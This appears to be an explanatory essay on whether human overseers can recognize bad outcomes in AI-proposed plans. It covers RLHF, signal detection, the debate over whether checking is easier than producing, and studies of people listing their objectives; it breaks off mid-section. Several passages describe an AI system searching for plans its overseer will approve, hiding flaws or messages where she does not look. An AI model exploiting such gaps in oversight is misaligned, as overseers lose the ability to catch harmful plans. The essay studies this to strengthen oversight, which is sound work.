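# Can people recognize a bad future when shown one they could not have imagined?

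## What it takes to recognize a bad outcome

People often oversee AI systems by approving or rejecting what the systems propose. Suppose a regional water authority asks an AI system how to end its summer shortages. The system returns a plan for canals, wells and new water prices, along with a description of how the region would look in thirty years if the authority carried it out. An official reads both and has to approve or reject the plan. She is the *overseer*, the person whose approval or rating decides what an AI system does or learns. She could not have drawn up the plan herself, and if someone had asked her beforehand to list everything that might go wrong with the region's water, she would have missed some things. Her approval protects the region only if she can recognize a bad future when she reads about it, even one that would never have occurred to her.

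Smaller versions of this scene are already routine. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). So people do say no, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they reject the right plans.

### How approval trains and directs AI systems

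In the water case, the system does nothing until the official approves. Approval also shapes what systems learn in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in detail. It starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue text. Developers first train it further on good answers that people wrote. Then they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that scores any answer by predicting how people would judge it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, because it may otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. Newer variants replace some of the human judgments with feedback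 from another AI, or with rewards that a program can check.

The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. When a person picks the less terrible of two terrible plans, the choice is therefore evidence about which plan is better, but not about whether either should go ahead.

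Designers rely on human judgment because they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple definition tends to satisfy it without doing what the person wanted. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), warned that getting a complex goal even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behavior. The paper's method of learning from human judgment was meant for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

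A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this an explicit assumption: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If so, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. The same hope extends to disasters, since a designer may not need to list every bad outcome if the overseer will recognize one when she sees it. Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds, though the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* calls it "a very general principle".

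The assumption conflates three abilities. *Generation* is producing an item unaided, such as a plan or a list of possible bad outcomes. *Recognition* is correctly judging an item to be bad or good, even if one could not have produced it. *Verification* is checking whether a given answer, plan or outcome meets a standard. The official can verify that the canals stay within budget by adding up the figures. Nobody has written a comparable standard for whether the region in the description would be a bad place to live, so she has to rely on recognition to judge that. Recognition also implies success. If she checks every figure but approves a plan that ruins the region, she has failed to recognize a bad outcome despite all her verification.

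### Overlooked and unimaginable outcomes

Some outcomes missing from the official's list are *overlooked*, meaning she had the knowledge and concepts to think of them but didn't. For example, she may know that heavy pumping near a coast can draw salt water into the wells, but not think of it when making the list. An outcome is *unimaginable* if she could not have thought of it because she lacked the knowledge or concepts.

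Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013), a paper in economic theory, defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An official who wonders whether the wells will turn salty lacks information, which a measurement could provide. If the question has never occurred to her, she has no reason to order the measurement.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for both lapses and conceptual gaps. Their example of a conceptual gap is early industrialists, who could not have considered a global greenhouse effect. Their example of a lapse is someone who weighs up careers carefully but forgets about health. They concede that the line between the two is "far from sharp", and one of their cases is hard to classify. A conservationist thinks about releasing a moth to eat an invasive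 cactus, but fails to consider that the moth might eat native plants instead. The possibility may have slipped her mind, or the ecology of her day may have given her little reason to think of it.

Unimaginable outcomes are the harder problem for overseeing AI, because a system that knows more than its overseer may bring about things she has no concept of. Most of the evidence is about overlooked outcomes, which are much easier to test in experiments, and success with those does not automatically carry over to unimaginable ones. A one-sentence reminder is enough for someone who forgot about the salt, because she can then judge the outcome from what she already knows. If she had never heard of the mechanism, she would need either to learn it from the description or to have a description that let her judge the outcome without it.

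When Iceland's first hydropower plant was built in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Suppose an adviser had given the decision-makers a description of a coal-burning world a century later. Most of them would have made little of "The air holds a quarter more carbonic acid," but they could have understood "The glaciers are shrinking and the sea floods coastal towns" without knowing any chemistry. People may therefore be able to recognize a bad outcome they could not have imagined if the description states its effects in familiar terms, which gives whoever writes the description a large influence over whether they recognize it.

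### The four steps of recognition

A judge can recognize a bad outcome from a description only if the description contains the bad feature and the judge notices it, works out what it leads to, and counts it as bad.

Someone renting an apartment can fail at each of these. A listing leaves out the bar downstairs, so even a careful reader won't learn about it. Another listing mentions in its last line that the tenant pays for the old electric heating, but the tenant skims past it. A couple read that the top-floor rooms have a black roof and large west-facing windows, and sign without working out how hot the rooms will get in July. A man sees that his office is ninety minutes away and correctly calculates that he will spend three hours a day on trains, but he thinks of this as time to read, and by November he hates the commute.

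Each step depends on the one before, so a judge who gets through each of the four steps nine times in ten catches $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the bad outcomes. Failures at different steps also need different remedies. More time and better training don't help a judge whose description omits the bar. An explanation of how heat builds up under a black roof would have saved the couple, but a similar explanation would not have helped the commuter, who had already done the calculations.

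By 1904 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had realized, as the early industrialists could not, that industry might noticeably raise the carbon dioxide in the air within a few centuries, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*. He thought the change could be beneficial. In a popular book of 1908, quoted in the magazine Distillations, he hoped for "ages with more equable and better climates" and for much larger harvests. He may have failed at the last step, because his values led him to count a bad outcome as good, or earlier, because he hadn't worked out the consequences. Had he traced the warming through to droughts and rising seas, he might well have called it bad. It is often impossible to tell from someone's verdict alone which of these mistakes they made.

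### Misses and false alarms

A judge can err by approving something bad, called a *miss*, or by rejecting something good, called a *false alarm*. The terms come from signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence. NYU's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* open with the example of a radiologist, who may miss a tumor that is on the scan or report one that is not there.

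Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 plans, of which 10 are bad, and an overseer catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. She stops 9 bad plans and approves 1. She also rejects 99 of the 990 good plans, so only one in twelve of the 108 plans she rejects is bad. If she caught only 50% of the bad plans, she would approve 5 of them and still reject 99 good plans.

| Overseer | Bad plans approved | Good plans rejected | Correct verdicts |
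|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of bad plans | 1 | 99 | 90.0% |
| Catches 50% of bad plans | 5 | 99 | 89.6% |
| Approves everything unread | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |

When bad plans are rare, the share of correct verdicts (the last column) mostly measures how an overseer treats good plans. At the lower catch rate, five times as many bad plans get through, yet that share falls by less than half a percentage point. An overseer who approved every plan without reading it would score higher on this measure than an overseer with either catch rate.

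A fair test of an overseer has to include good plans as well as bad ones. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and claims to remember every one. That person gets a perfect score but may remember none of them. Similarly, an overseer who rejects every plan would get a perfect score on a test that included only bad plans.

The theory separates how well a judge can tell good from bad from how readily she says no. In its simplest version, the signs of trouble in a plan vary in strength along one bell curve for good plans and another, of the same width but further along, for bad ones. The judge sets a cut-off and rejects whatever exceeds it. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

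$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The overseer who catches 90% has a $d'$ of about 2.56. At a 50% catch rate and the same false alarms it is 1.28, so the drop reflects a real loss of discernment and not just a more lenient mood.

The judge chooses where to put the cut-off, as Wixted stresses, though instructions and incentives can move it. A stricter cut-off catches more bad plans but also rejects more good ones. To catch 99% of bad plans without getting better at telling good plans from bad, the better overseer would have to reject about 400 of the 990 good ones, which few water authorities would accept.

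### Confirming a flaw and certifying that there is none

Rejecting a plan takes a different kind of evidence from approving it. Suppose a colleague tells the official that the new canal will drain a marsh that feeds the wells of three villages. This is a *pointer*, a statement of where a flaw lies, which the official can check. She sends a hydrologist to the marsh. If the colleague is right and losing the wells is serious enough, the official can reject the plan without judging the rest of its forty pages.

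One example is enough to show that the plan has a flaw, but to certify that it has none, she would have to rule out every possible flaw, including the marsh, the salt, the farmers whom the new prices drive out of business, and problems nobody has mentioned. She cannot list them all, and if she cannot imagine some of them, more effort will not complete the list.

The conservationist with the moth is in this position. Steele and Stefánsson lay out her decision as a table with two options, releasing the moth or continuing to uproot the cactus by hand, and two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus or that it does not. Even if she checks all four cells perfectly, she can conclude that the worst result of a release is wasted money, because the table has no column for a moth that eats native plants. The example is based on a real episode in Australia in the 1920s, when the moth did destroy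 the cactus. Some other imported pest controls ended badly. Approving the release turned out to be right, but that does not show that anyone had ruled out the bad outcomes.

The difficulty remains even if an AI assistant gives its own opinion of the plan. Leike and colleagues accept that evaluating an answer may be no easier than producing one when the answer is only yes or no, but they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. An explanation for "unsafe" can point to a single flaw, but an explanation for "safe" has to cover every way the plan could go wrong. To check it, the official must think of what it leaves out, which is the kind of generation she hoped to avoid.

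Real overseers accept less than a certificate. They check where flaws are likely and approve a plan when the remaining risk seems small enough for what is at stake. This is sensible when flaws fall more or less at random. It is much less sensible when a system has searched through many plans for one the overseer will like, because the flaws that remain tend to be where she does not look.

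## Is checking easier than producing? The dispute in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether someone in the official's position can do her job. Optimists think she can, because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. They tend to use "evaluation" and "verification" for any kind of judging, so they sometimes use a sound argument about verification to support a conclusion about recognition.

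### The optimists' argument

Their argument has four premises:

1. People can train an AI system to do anything they can evaluate, including things they could not do themselves.
2. In most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
3. Where people cannot evaluate the work unaided, an AI assistant can give them pointers, and it is easier to check a pointer than to find the flaw.
4. The work that matters most for safety, such as alignment research and plans for the future, belongs to these fields.

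Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, supports the second premise with everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, makes a similar case from working life. He points out that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He was commenting on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, one of the main skeptics.

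The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that it is fairly easy to tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good, and much harder to bring it about. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model is often a small addition to a much larger language model, which suggests to him that judging is easier to learn than generating. He adds that a judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, which in signal detection terms is a strict cut-off. This only helps a judge who has doubts, so it would not have helped Arrhenius, who looked forward to a warmer climate.

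For the third premise, Leike uses the example of a large program full of subtle bugs. A person would struggle to find them, but if a second AI system tells her which line fails on which input, she can check that line herself. He imagines people training an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, using it to judge harder tasks, training a better assistant on those, and so on. He concedes that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant.

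He is mainly concerned with alignment research. He argues that if new ideas in the field were as hard to evaluate as to come up with, researchers could not convince one another and would have to wait until everyone had the same idea independently. He was less sure about economic policy, because he did not know whether people have a good way to tell which policies are good. The official's water plan is much more like an economic policy than a smartphone.

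### What the class NP does and does not show

The best-known theoretical support for the second premise comes from computer science. Suppose the water authority must spend a grant to the last dollar, and an official wants to know whether any combination of sixty possible projects costs exactly that much. There are $2^{60}$ combinations, more than a billion billion, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such list of costs. But if a colleague proposes a combination, the official can check it with at most 59 additions.

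Computer scientists place a yes-or-no problem in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and most researchers expect that the answer is no. The question was still open on November 28, 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, published the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished discoveries, but no solution.

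The official would learn little even from a proof that P and NP differ. It would establish that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution, but not that her own problem has quickly checkable answers. NP also requires quickly checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. If no combination of projects uses up the grant exactly, no known kind of short proof would always show this. The claim that a plan has a flaw resembles a "yes," since pointing to the flaw can prove it, but the claim that a plan has no flaw resembles a "no." A commenter on Wentworth's essay makes this point about checking that a plan hides no dangerous message.

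*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. On the looser reading, AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking encryption. This is mixed news for overseers, because as answers become easier to produce, more of the remaining work falls on whoever has to check them.

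### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, mathematics provided an unusually clear example of an answer that was hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to take each point $(x, y, z)$ to another point, where the coordinates may be complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near a point. If it is never zero, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be reversed, and so never sends two distant points to the same place either.

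On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced this map, which he had found with the help of the company's AI system Claude Fable:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet it sends the three points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same place, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the second point, the last line gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and the other lines are no harder to check. The whole counterexample fits in a social media post, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,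 an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly. Finding it is harder. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must vanish, but a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

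Mathematicians could accept the map as a counterexample without understanding why it worked. Tao wrote that in this form it looks like a "massive miracle." The geometric explanations came later. Mathematicians could tell that the counterexample was right because they had long agreed on what would refute the conjecture, and because they could finish the check with some arithmetic. One such map is enough to refute it. In two dimensions, where nobody had found a counterexample, the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote.

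### Programs that halt

Wentworth thinks the optimists have generalized from problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. Within NP, checking is easier than solving, but a problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as a single line that prints "hello", but no general method can decide for every program whether it halts.

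If someone had such a method, they could write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the method to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If it would, Contrary runs forever, and if it wouldn't, Contrary halts. When run on its own text, Contrary would then halt if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so no such method can exist.

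Commenters objected that the comparison is uneven, because the writer picks one program while the checker has to handle all of them. Wentworth replied that this is what makes checking hard when there is an adversary. An overseer does not choose which plans reach her. If a system has searched for plans that she will approve, her method has to work on whatever the search finds. The *selection pressure* on a plan is how strongly the search or training favored plans she would approve. When it is high, a good record on ordinary plans may be weak evidence about this one.

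Christiano answered that the customer can refuse cases that are hard to check. If she orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile instead of using precision instruments. Similarly, if she orders a program that halts and gets one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter would have the programmer attach a proof that the program halts, and would return any proof that is too hard to check.

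This answers the halting example well, because an overseer doesn't have to be able to check every plan if she can reject the ones she cannot check. This leads to more false alarms, since she will reject good plans that nobody can explain to her. She also has to know which plans she can check, because she may confidently approve a plan that looks simple but contains a trick.

Christiano expects that someone could then show her the trick. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, whose participants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and judged that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence. He cited juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's reasoning and still have a reputation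 for unreliable verdicts, though another commenter thought jurors might misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where the correct answer eventually becomes known. If nobody can follow Alice's argument that a program is insecure, she can prove it by breaking into the program, but the equivalent demonstration for a thirty-year plan is to carry it out.

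Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how reliable an overseer has to be. Wentworth wrote that if missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. Christiano answered that under the same penalty for making an error, nobody would be competent to write them, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Whether that chance is enough depends on how much harm a missed error does. An auditor who catches half of all frauds may deter many more, but an overseer who catches half of the plans that would permanently ruin the region still approves the rest.

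### Air conditioners with one hose

Wentworth's other example is the portable air conditioner with one hose, which people buy and use without noticing its flaw. It takes air from the room and blows it, heated, out of the window through the hose, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A unit with two hoses draws that air from outdoors through the second hose, so it doesn't pull warm air into the room. Wentworth maintains that buyers would gladly pay for the second hose if they recognized the problem.

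He announced a test in *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022), where Christiano set out in the comments how much cooling he thought the single hose wastes:

$$\text{share of cooling lost} = \frac{T_{\text{outdoor}} - T_{\text{room}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{room}}}$$

The denominator is proportional to the heat that a given amount of exhaust air carries out, and the numerator to the heat that the same amount of outdoor air brings in. If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F in the room, and the exhaust is 120°F, the unit loses 10/40, or a quarter, of its cooling. A second hose would then improve the cooling by a third. Christiano expected a loss of 25–30% in typical use. Wentworth's median guess was that the second hose would double the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature, and he predicted that the gap would grow by at least 50%.

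Wentworth fitted a cardboard second hose to his own one-hose unit, hung thermometers around the room, and ran the machine with and without the extra hose. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* contains his measurements, in degrees Fahrenheit:

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, low fan | 20.6 | 22.7 | 10% |
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, high fan | 18.7 | 22.2 | 19% |
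| Cooling compared with the unit switched off, high fan | 2.6 | 5.1 | about 100% |

Wentworth's prediction failed, and Christiano's guess of 33–43% for the same gap was also too high. But even with the unit off, the room was 13.1 degrees cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighboring rooms were cool. Wentworth therefore recalculated with the switched-off room as the baseline. The result, shown in the last row, was roughly the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not announced it beforehand. Suspicion was warranted, since subtracting 13.1 from both high-fan gaps instead gives an improvement of only about 60%. The two methods differ because it was cooler outdoors during the switched-off test.

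Several commenters rejected Wentworth's conclusion about buyers. One estimated that the unit had cooled the room to about 66°F with a single hose, so it had done its job. The same commenter argued that a good two-hose model needs a new design, which would cost much more than the $20 Wentworth allowed for a hose. Another found that only 3 of 694 models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses, and thought this sensible in a country where people need cooling a few days a year. A third had knowingly bought a one-hose unit. But a commenter who had worked on energy efficiency rules estimated that a smaller two-hose unit would give more cooling for the money.

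The temperature readings could not show whether buyers overlook the flaw or know about it and don't mind. To find out, someone would have to explain the second hose to buyers and see how many changed their minds. Wentworth concludes from the case that if it takes unusual technical knowledge to recognize some flaws, there are probably others that nobody recognizes because nobody has the knowledge yet. Such flaws would be unimaginable and not just overlooked, but the air conditioner is not an example, because an amateur can explain its defect with a diagram.

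In one small case in the discussion, a pointer did work. Christiano had assumed that air leaving through the hose draws in an equal amount of extra outdoor air. A commenter pointed out that the lower pressure also reduces the air leaking out of the building, which roughly halves the effect. Christiano had missed this but saw that it was right when he read it, and he connected the episode to his view that verification is easier than generation. He had also overestimated the exhaust temperature, and the two errors cancelled out.

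### Outputs too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than Wentworth. In "AGI Ruin" (2022) he argues that if an output of a very capable AI is powerful enough to save the world, people cannot check it before using it. Such an output takes effect through a long chain of events in a world that people only partly understand. The AI may also have searched through options that no human would consider, so people cannot predict its actions by asking what they would do.

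Christiano argues in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022) that the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is far easier than producing in almost every field of practical research and development. He also rejects the assumption that safety depends on one decisive act, since he thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, including alignment research.

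The Jacobian map is a powerful result that people can check, but its correctness doesn't depend on what happens after publication. Yudkowsky's argument has more force for outputs like the water plan, whose quality depends on what happens after the official approves it. The many smaller contributions Christiano describes help here if people can see what each one did before they approve the next. They help less when the damage takes decades to appear or nobody can undo it.

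Much then depends on which kinds of work people can evaluate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", sorts research by how people judge it. In what he calls "number go up" fields, researchers have a clear score, such as how well a language model predicts text from the internet. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and what it means. These judgments are fuzzier, but researchers tend to reach agreement through further experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people think and argue until they reach a view, with no later result to check it against.

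Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing experimental alignment research over to AI, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, and hopes that AIs doing experimental research could first test and improve the methods for evaluating it. He also points out that people rarely judge work by the work alone. They trust a colleague's paper partly because they have reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get it right, and evidence of this may be harder to get for an AI system. Judging a described future largely involves futurism and ethics, where Carlsmith trusts human evaluation least.

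### What a described future lacks

Wentworth and Christiano agree that mathematics is comparatively easy to evaluate. Wentworth attributes this to precise definitions, which alignment researchers do not yet have for the things they care about. Christiano replies that people can also recognize a good definition more easily than they can invent one. The people who checked the Jacobian map didn't need to invent or recognize definitions, since the conjecture came with them.

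The official has no such agreed standard. Suppose that in the description, thirty years on, the three villages by the marsh have merged into a new town with better schools, and the marsh is gone. Two readers can accept every fact and still disagree about whether the region is worse off. Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line until they find the step that one of them got wrong, but the two readers may have made no mistake that either could point to.

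Her check also has no natural end, because every answer raises further questions and the description has to stop somewhere. She can ask where the new town gets its water, then how that affects the towns downstream, and then how the people there respond. Under Christiano's rule, she would send back any plan she cannot check. If she applied the rule strictly, she would have to reject every thirty-year plan, including the plan to leave things as they are.

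## Objectives people cannot list but recognize on sight

The official cannot trace every consequence of a thirty-year plan, but she can ask whether it gives her what she wants, such as reliable water, prices that farmers can pay, and villages that keep their wells. Decision researchers call these things *objectives*. If she forgets one, she is unlikely to check the plan against it. People are surprisingly bad at remembering what they care about, even though this requires no hard computation like the search through sixty projects.

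Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how bad people are at listing their own objectives. They had people list their objectives unaided and then pick out the ones that mattered from a longer list. This is about as direct a comparison of listing objectives with recognizing them as anyone has made.

### From a blank page to a master list

For their first study they recruited 84 MBA students at a charity event, of whom 62 completed the forms correctly. The students had to imagine that they were still choosing a business school, a decision they had all made in real life. They went through four steps:

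1. They listed every objective relevant to the choice on a page of blank lines.
2. They read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked all that mattered to them.
3. They matched their own objectives to the items they had ticked. One broad objective could match several items.
4. They ranked their ten most important objectives.

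A ticked item without a match was one that the student had recognized but not generated.

On average the students listed 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6. Of the ticked items, 6.0 matched something on their own lists, and they recognized the other 7.6 only on sight. Seventy-one percent of the students had left at least one of their five highest-ranked objectives off their own lists, and 10% had left off the one they ranked first.

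The students were more likely to think of important objectives than minor ones. Their own lists covered 44% of all the objectives they ticked but 72% of their top five. However, they ranked the objectives right after matching them to their own lists, so they could see which ones they had thought of themselves and may have favored those.

For the second study, the researchers therefore put about a week between matching and ranking. The 70 executive MBA students with usable answers circled their top ten in class and ranked them later by email. This time 35% had left out their most important objective. The delay may not fully explain the rise from 10%, because these students also started with shorter lists.

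The third study covered 28 students who were looking for summer internships at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder, and were encouraged to ask other people, but they still failed to list more than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated each objective from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. Those they had listed themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognized averaged 6.8.

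| Decision and participants | Items ticked | On own list | Recognized only on sight | Left out their top objective | Left out one of their top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, 62 full-time students | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10% | 71% |
| Business school, 70 executive students | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 35% | 79% |
| Summer internship, 28 students | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | no ranking | no ranking |

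Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate, a disk drive maker that bought about a dozen software firms in the 1990s and set out to merge them into one company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked what the company should achieve for its customers, shareholders and others, and sent each executive a written list to correct and extend. Together they named 39 objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half.

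When Keeney presented the combined list, the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence of recognition than the students' ticks, because a group can endorse a list without each member caring about everything on it.

### Low effort, easy ticks and hindsight

Ticking objectives on a master list takes less work than writing them down, so a student in a hurry might write a few and tick the rest later. Bond and colleagues reasoned that, if this were happening, the students with the shortest lists should have recognized the most new items. Instead, students who listed more also recognized slightly more, though the correlation (0.18) was too weak to distinguish from chance. This doesn't rule out haste, because students who care about many things will tend both to list more and to recognize more, which could hide its effect. The internship students'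 week of thinking and the executives' long interviews are better evidence that haste is not the whole explanation.

The students ticked only about half of each master list, which suggests they were not just accepting whatever sounded sensible. In the internship study, the researchers also added a decoy to the ratings, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had listed. It averaged 2.9. Improving one's communication skills, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7. Recognized objectives averaged 6.8, well above both, so the students were not simply calling everything important.

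But the decoy appeared only at the rating stage, not in the master lists, so the false-alarm rate for ticking is unknown. A student who ticked too freely would have looked good at recognition, like Wixted's person who sees only faces she has already studied. There is also no outside standard for which ticks were correct, since each student is the best available authority on what matters to her.

Hindsight could have distorted the two business school studies, because people may remember their reasons differently once they have chosen. But internship students who had not yet chosen showed the same gap. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) compared 154 students who were still looking for an internship with 141 who had already picked one. The first group listed 6.55 objectives on average and the second 6.22, a difference that could easily be chance.

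The possibility that the master list persuaded students to care about new things is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it comes from 20 doctoral students who listed their objectives for a dissertation topic. Before showing them any master list, the researchers gave them a second chance to add objectives under broad headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". Sixteen students added some. About a week later, they rated these additions at 7.3 on average, against 7.7 for their original objectives, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody had suggested these additions, so first lists leave out things people already care about.

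The matching step probably made the gap look smaller than it was. One student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers. The researchers accepted all such matches, so students got credit for objectives they had arguably not thought of.

### Which prompts helped

Psychologists distinguish *recall*, retrieving something from memory, from *recognition*, identifying it when it appears. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of remembering a name versus picking it from a list. To recall a name, a person has to find it in memory using whatever cues she has, while a list shows her the name.

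In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues draw on experiments by the psychologist Endel Tulving. He and a colleague found that people recall more words from a learned list when they are given the names of the words' categories. In another of his experiments, people learned 36 words. Some reread the list after every attempt to recall it, while others could reread it only after getting stuck three times. Both groups learned the words in about the same time, because words that seemed lost on one attempt often came back on the next.

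The researchers also asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had thought too narrowly. One said, "[I] got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things." Another 36% said they had not thought hard enough.

The 2008 data seemed to confirm that students' lists were narrow. The researchers sorted the master list from the first study into four categories. On average, students had listed 2.60 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst, whereas an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this difference would arise by chance, however, because the researchers identified each student's best and worst categories after seeing the lists.

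They then tested six ways of asking for more. A class of 295 students listed 6.4 internship objectives on average, and each student then got one of these prompts at random:

| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that people usually miss more than half; add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
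| Same warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning; add any, under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Politely asking students to check their lists had almost no effect, and the warning made the biggest difference. Students listed more objectives when given higher targets, but the headings did not reliably improve on the warning alone. Lack of effort therefore explains part of the gap, since most students could list more once they believed something was missing.

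These numbers count everything the students wrote down, including possible repeats. In the dissertation study, an average of 4.5 additions matched only 2.9 more items on the master list. The internship students rated their additions as highly as their original objectives, but they had been warned that the objectives people miss are just as important.

In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who started with four sample objectives missed an average of 10.8 objectives that they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for those who started with a blank page. Memory researchers call this effect *part-list cueing*: seeing some items from a set can make the others harder to recall. Students who started with category headings listed more objectives than those with a blank page (12.7 against 9.2), but they missed just as many. If risks work like objectives, an official who reads three sample risks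 at the top of a plan may find it harder to think of others.

No prompt could substitute for showing people the master list. Even after their second attempt, the doctoral students recognized about nine objectives on it that they had not written down.

### Language models that judge better than they list

Developers increasingly use language models to write the answer keys and tests for grading other models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that can judge single answers well can also list every correct one. In their cleanest test, they showed models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models had to list every word that fit the rule in one task and judge each word separately, yes or no, in the other.

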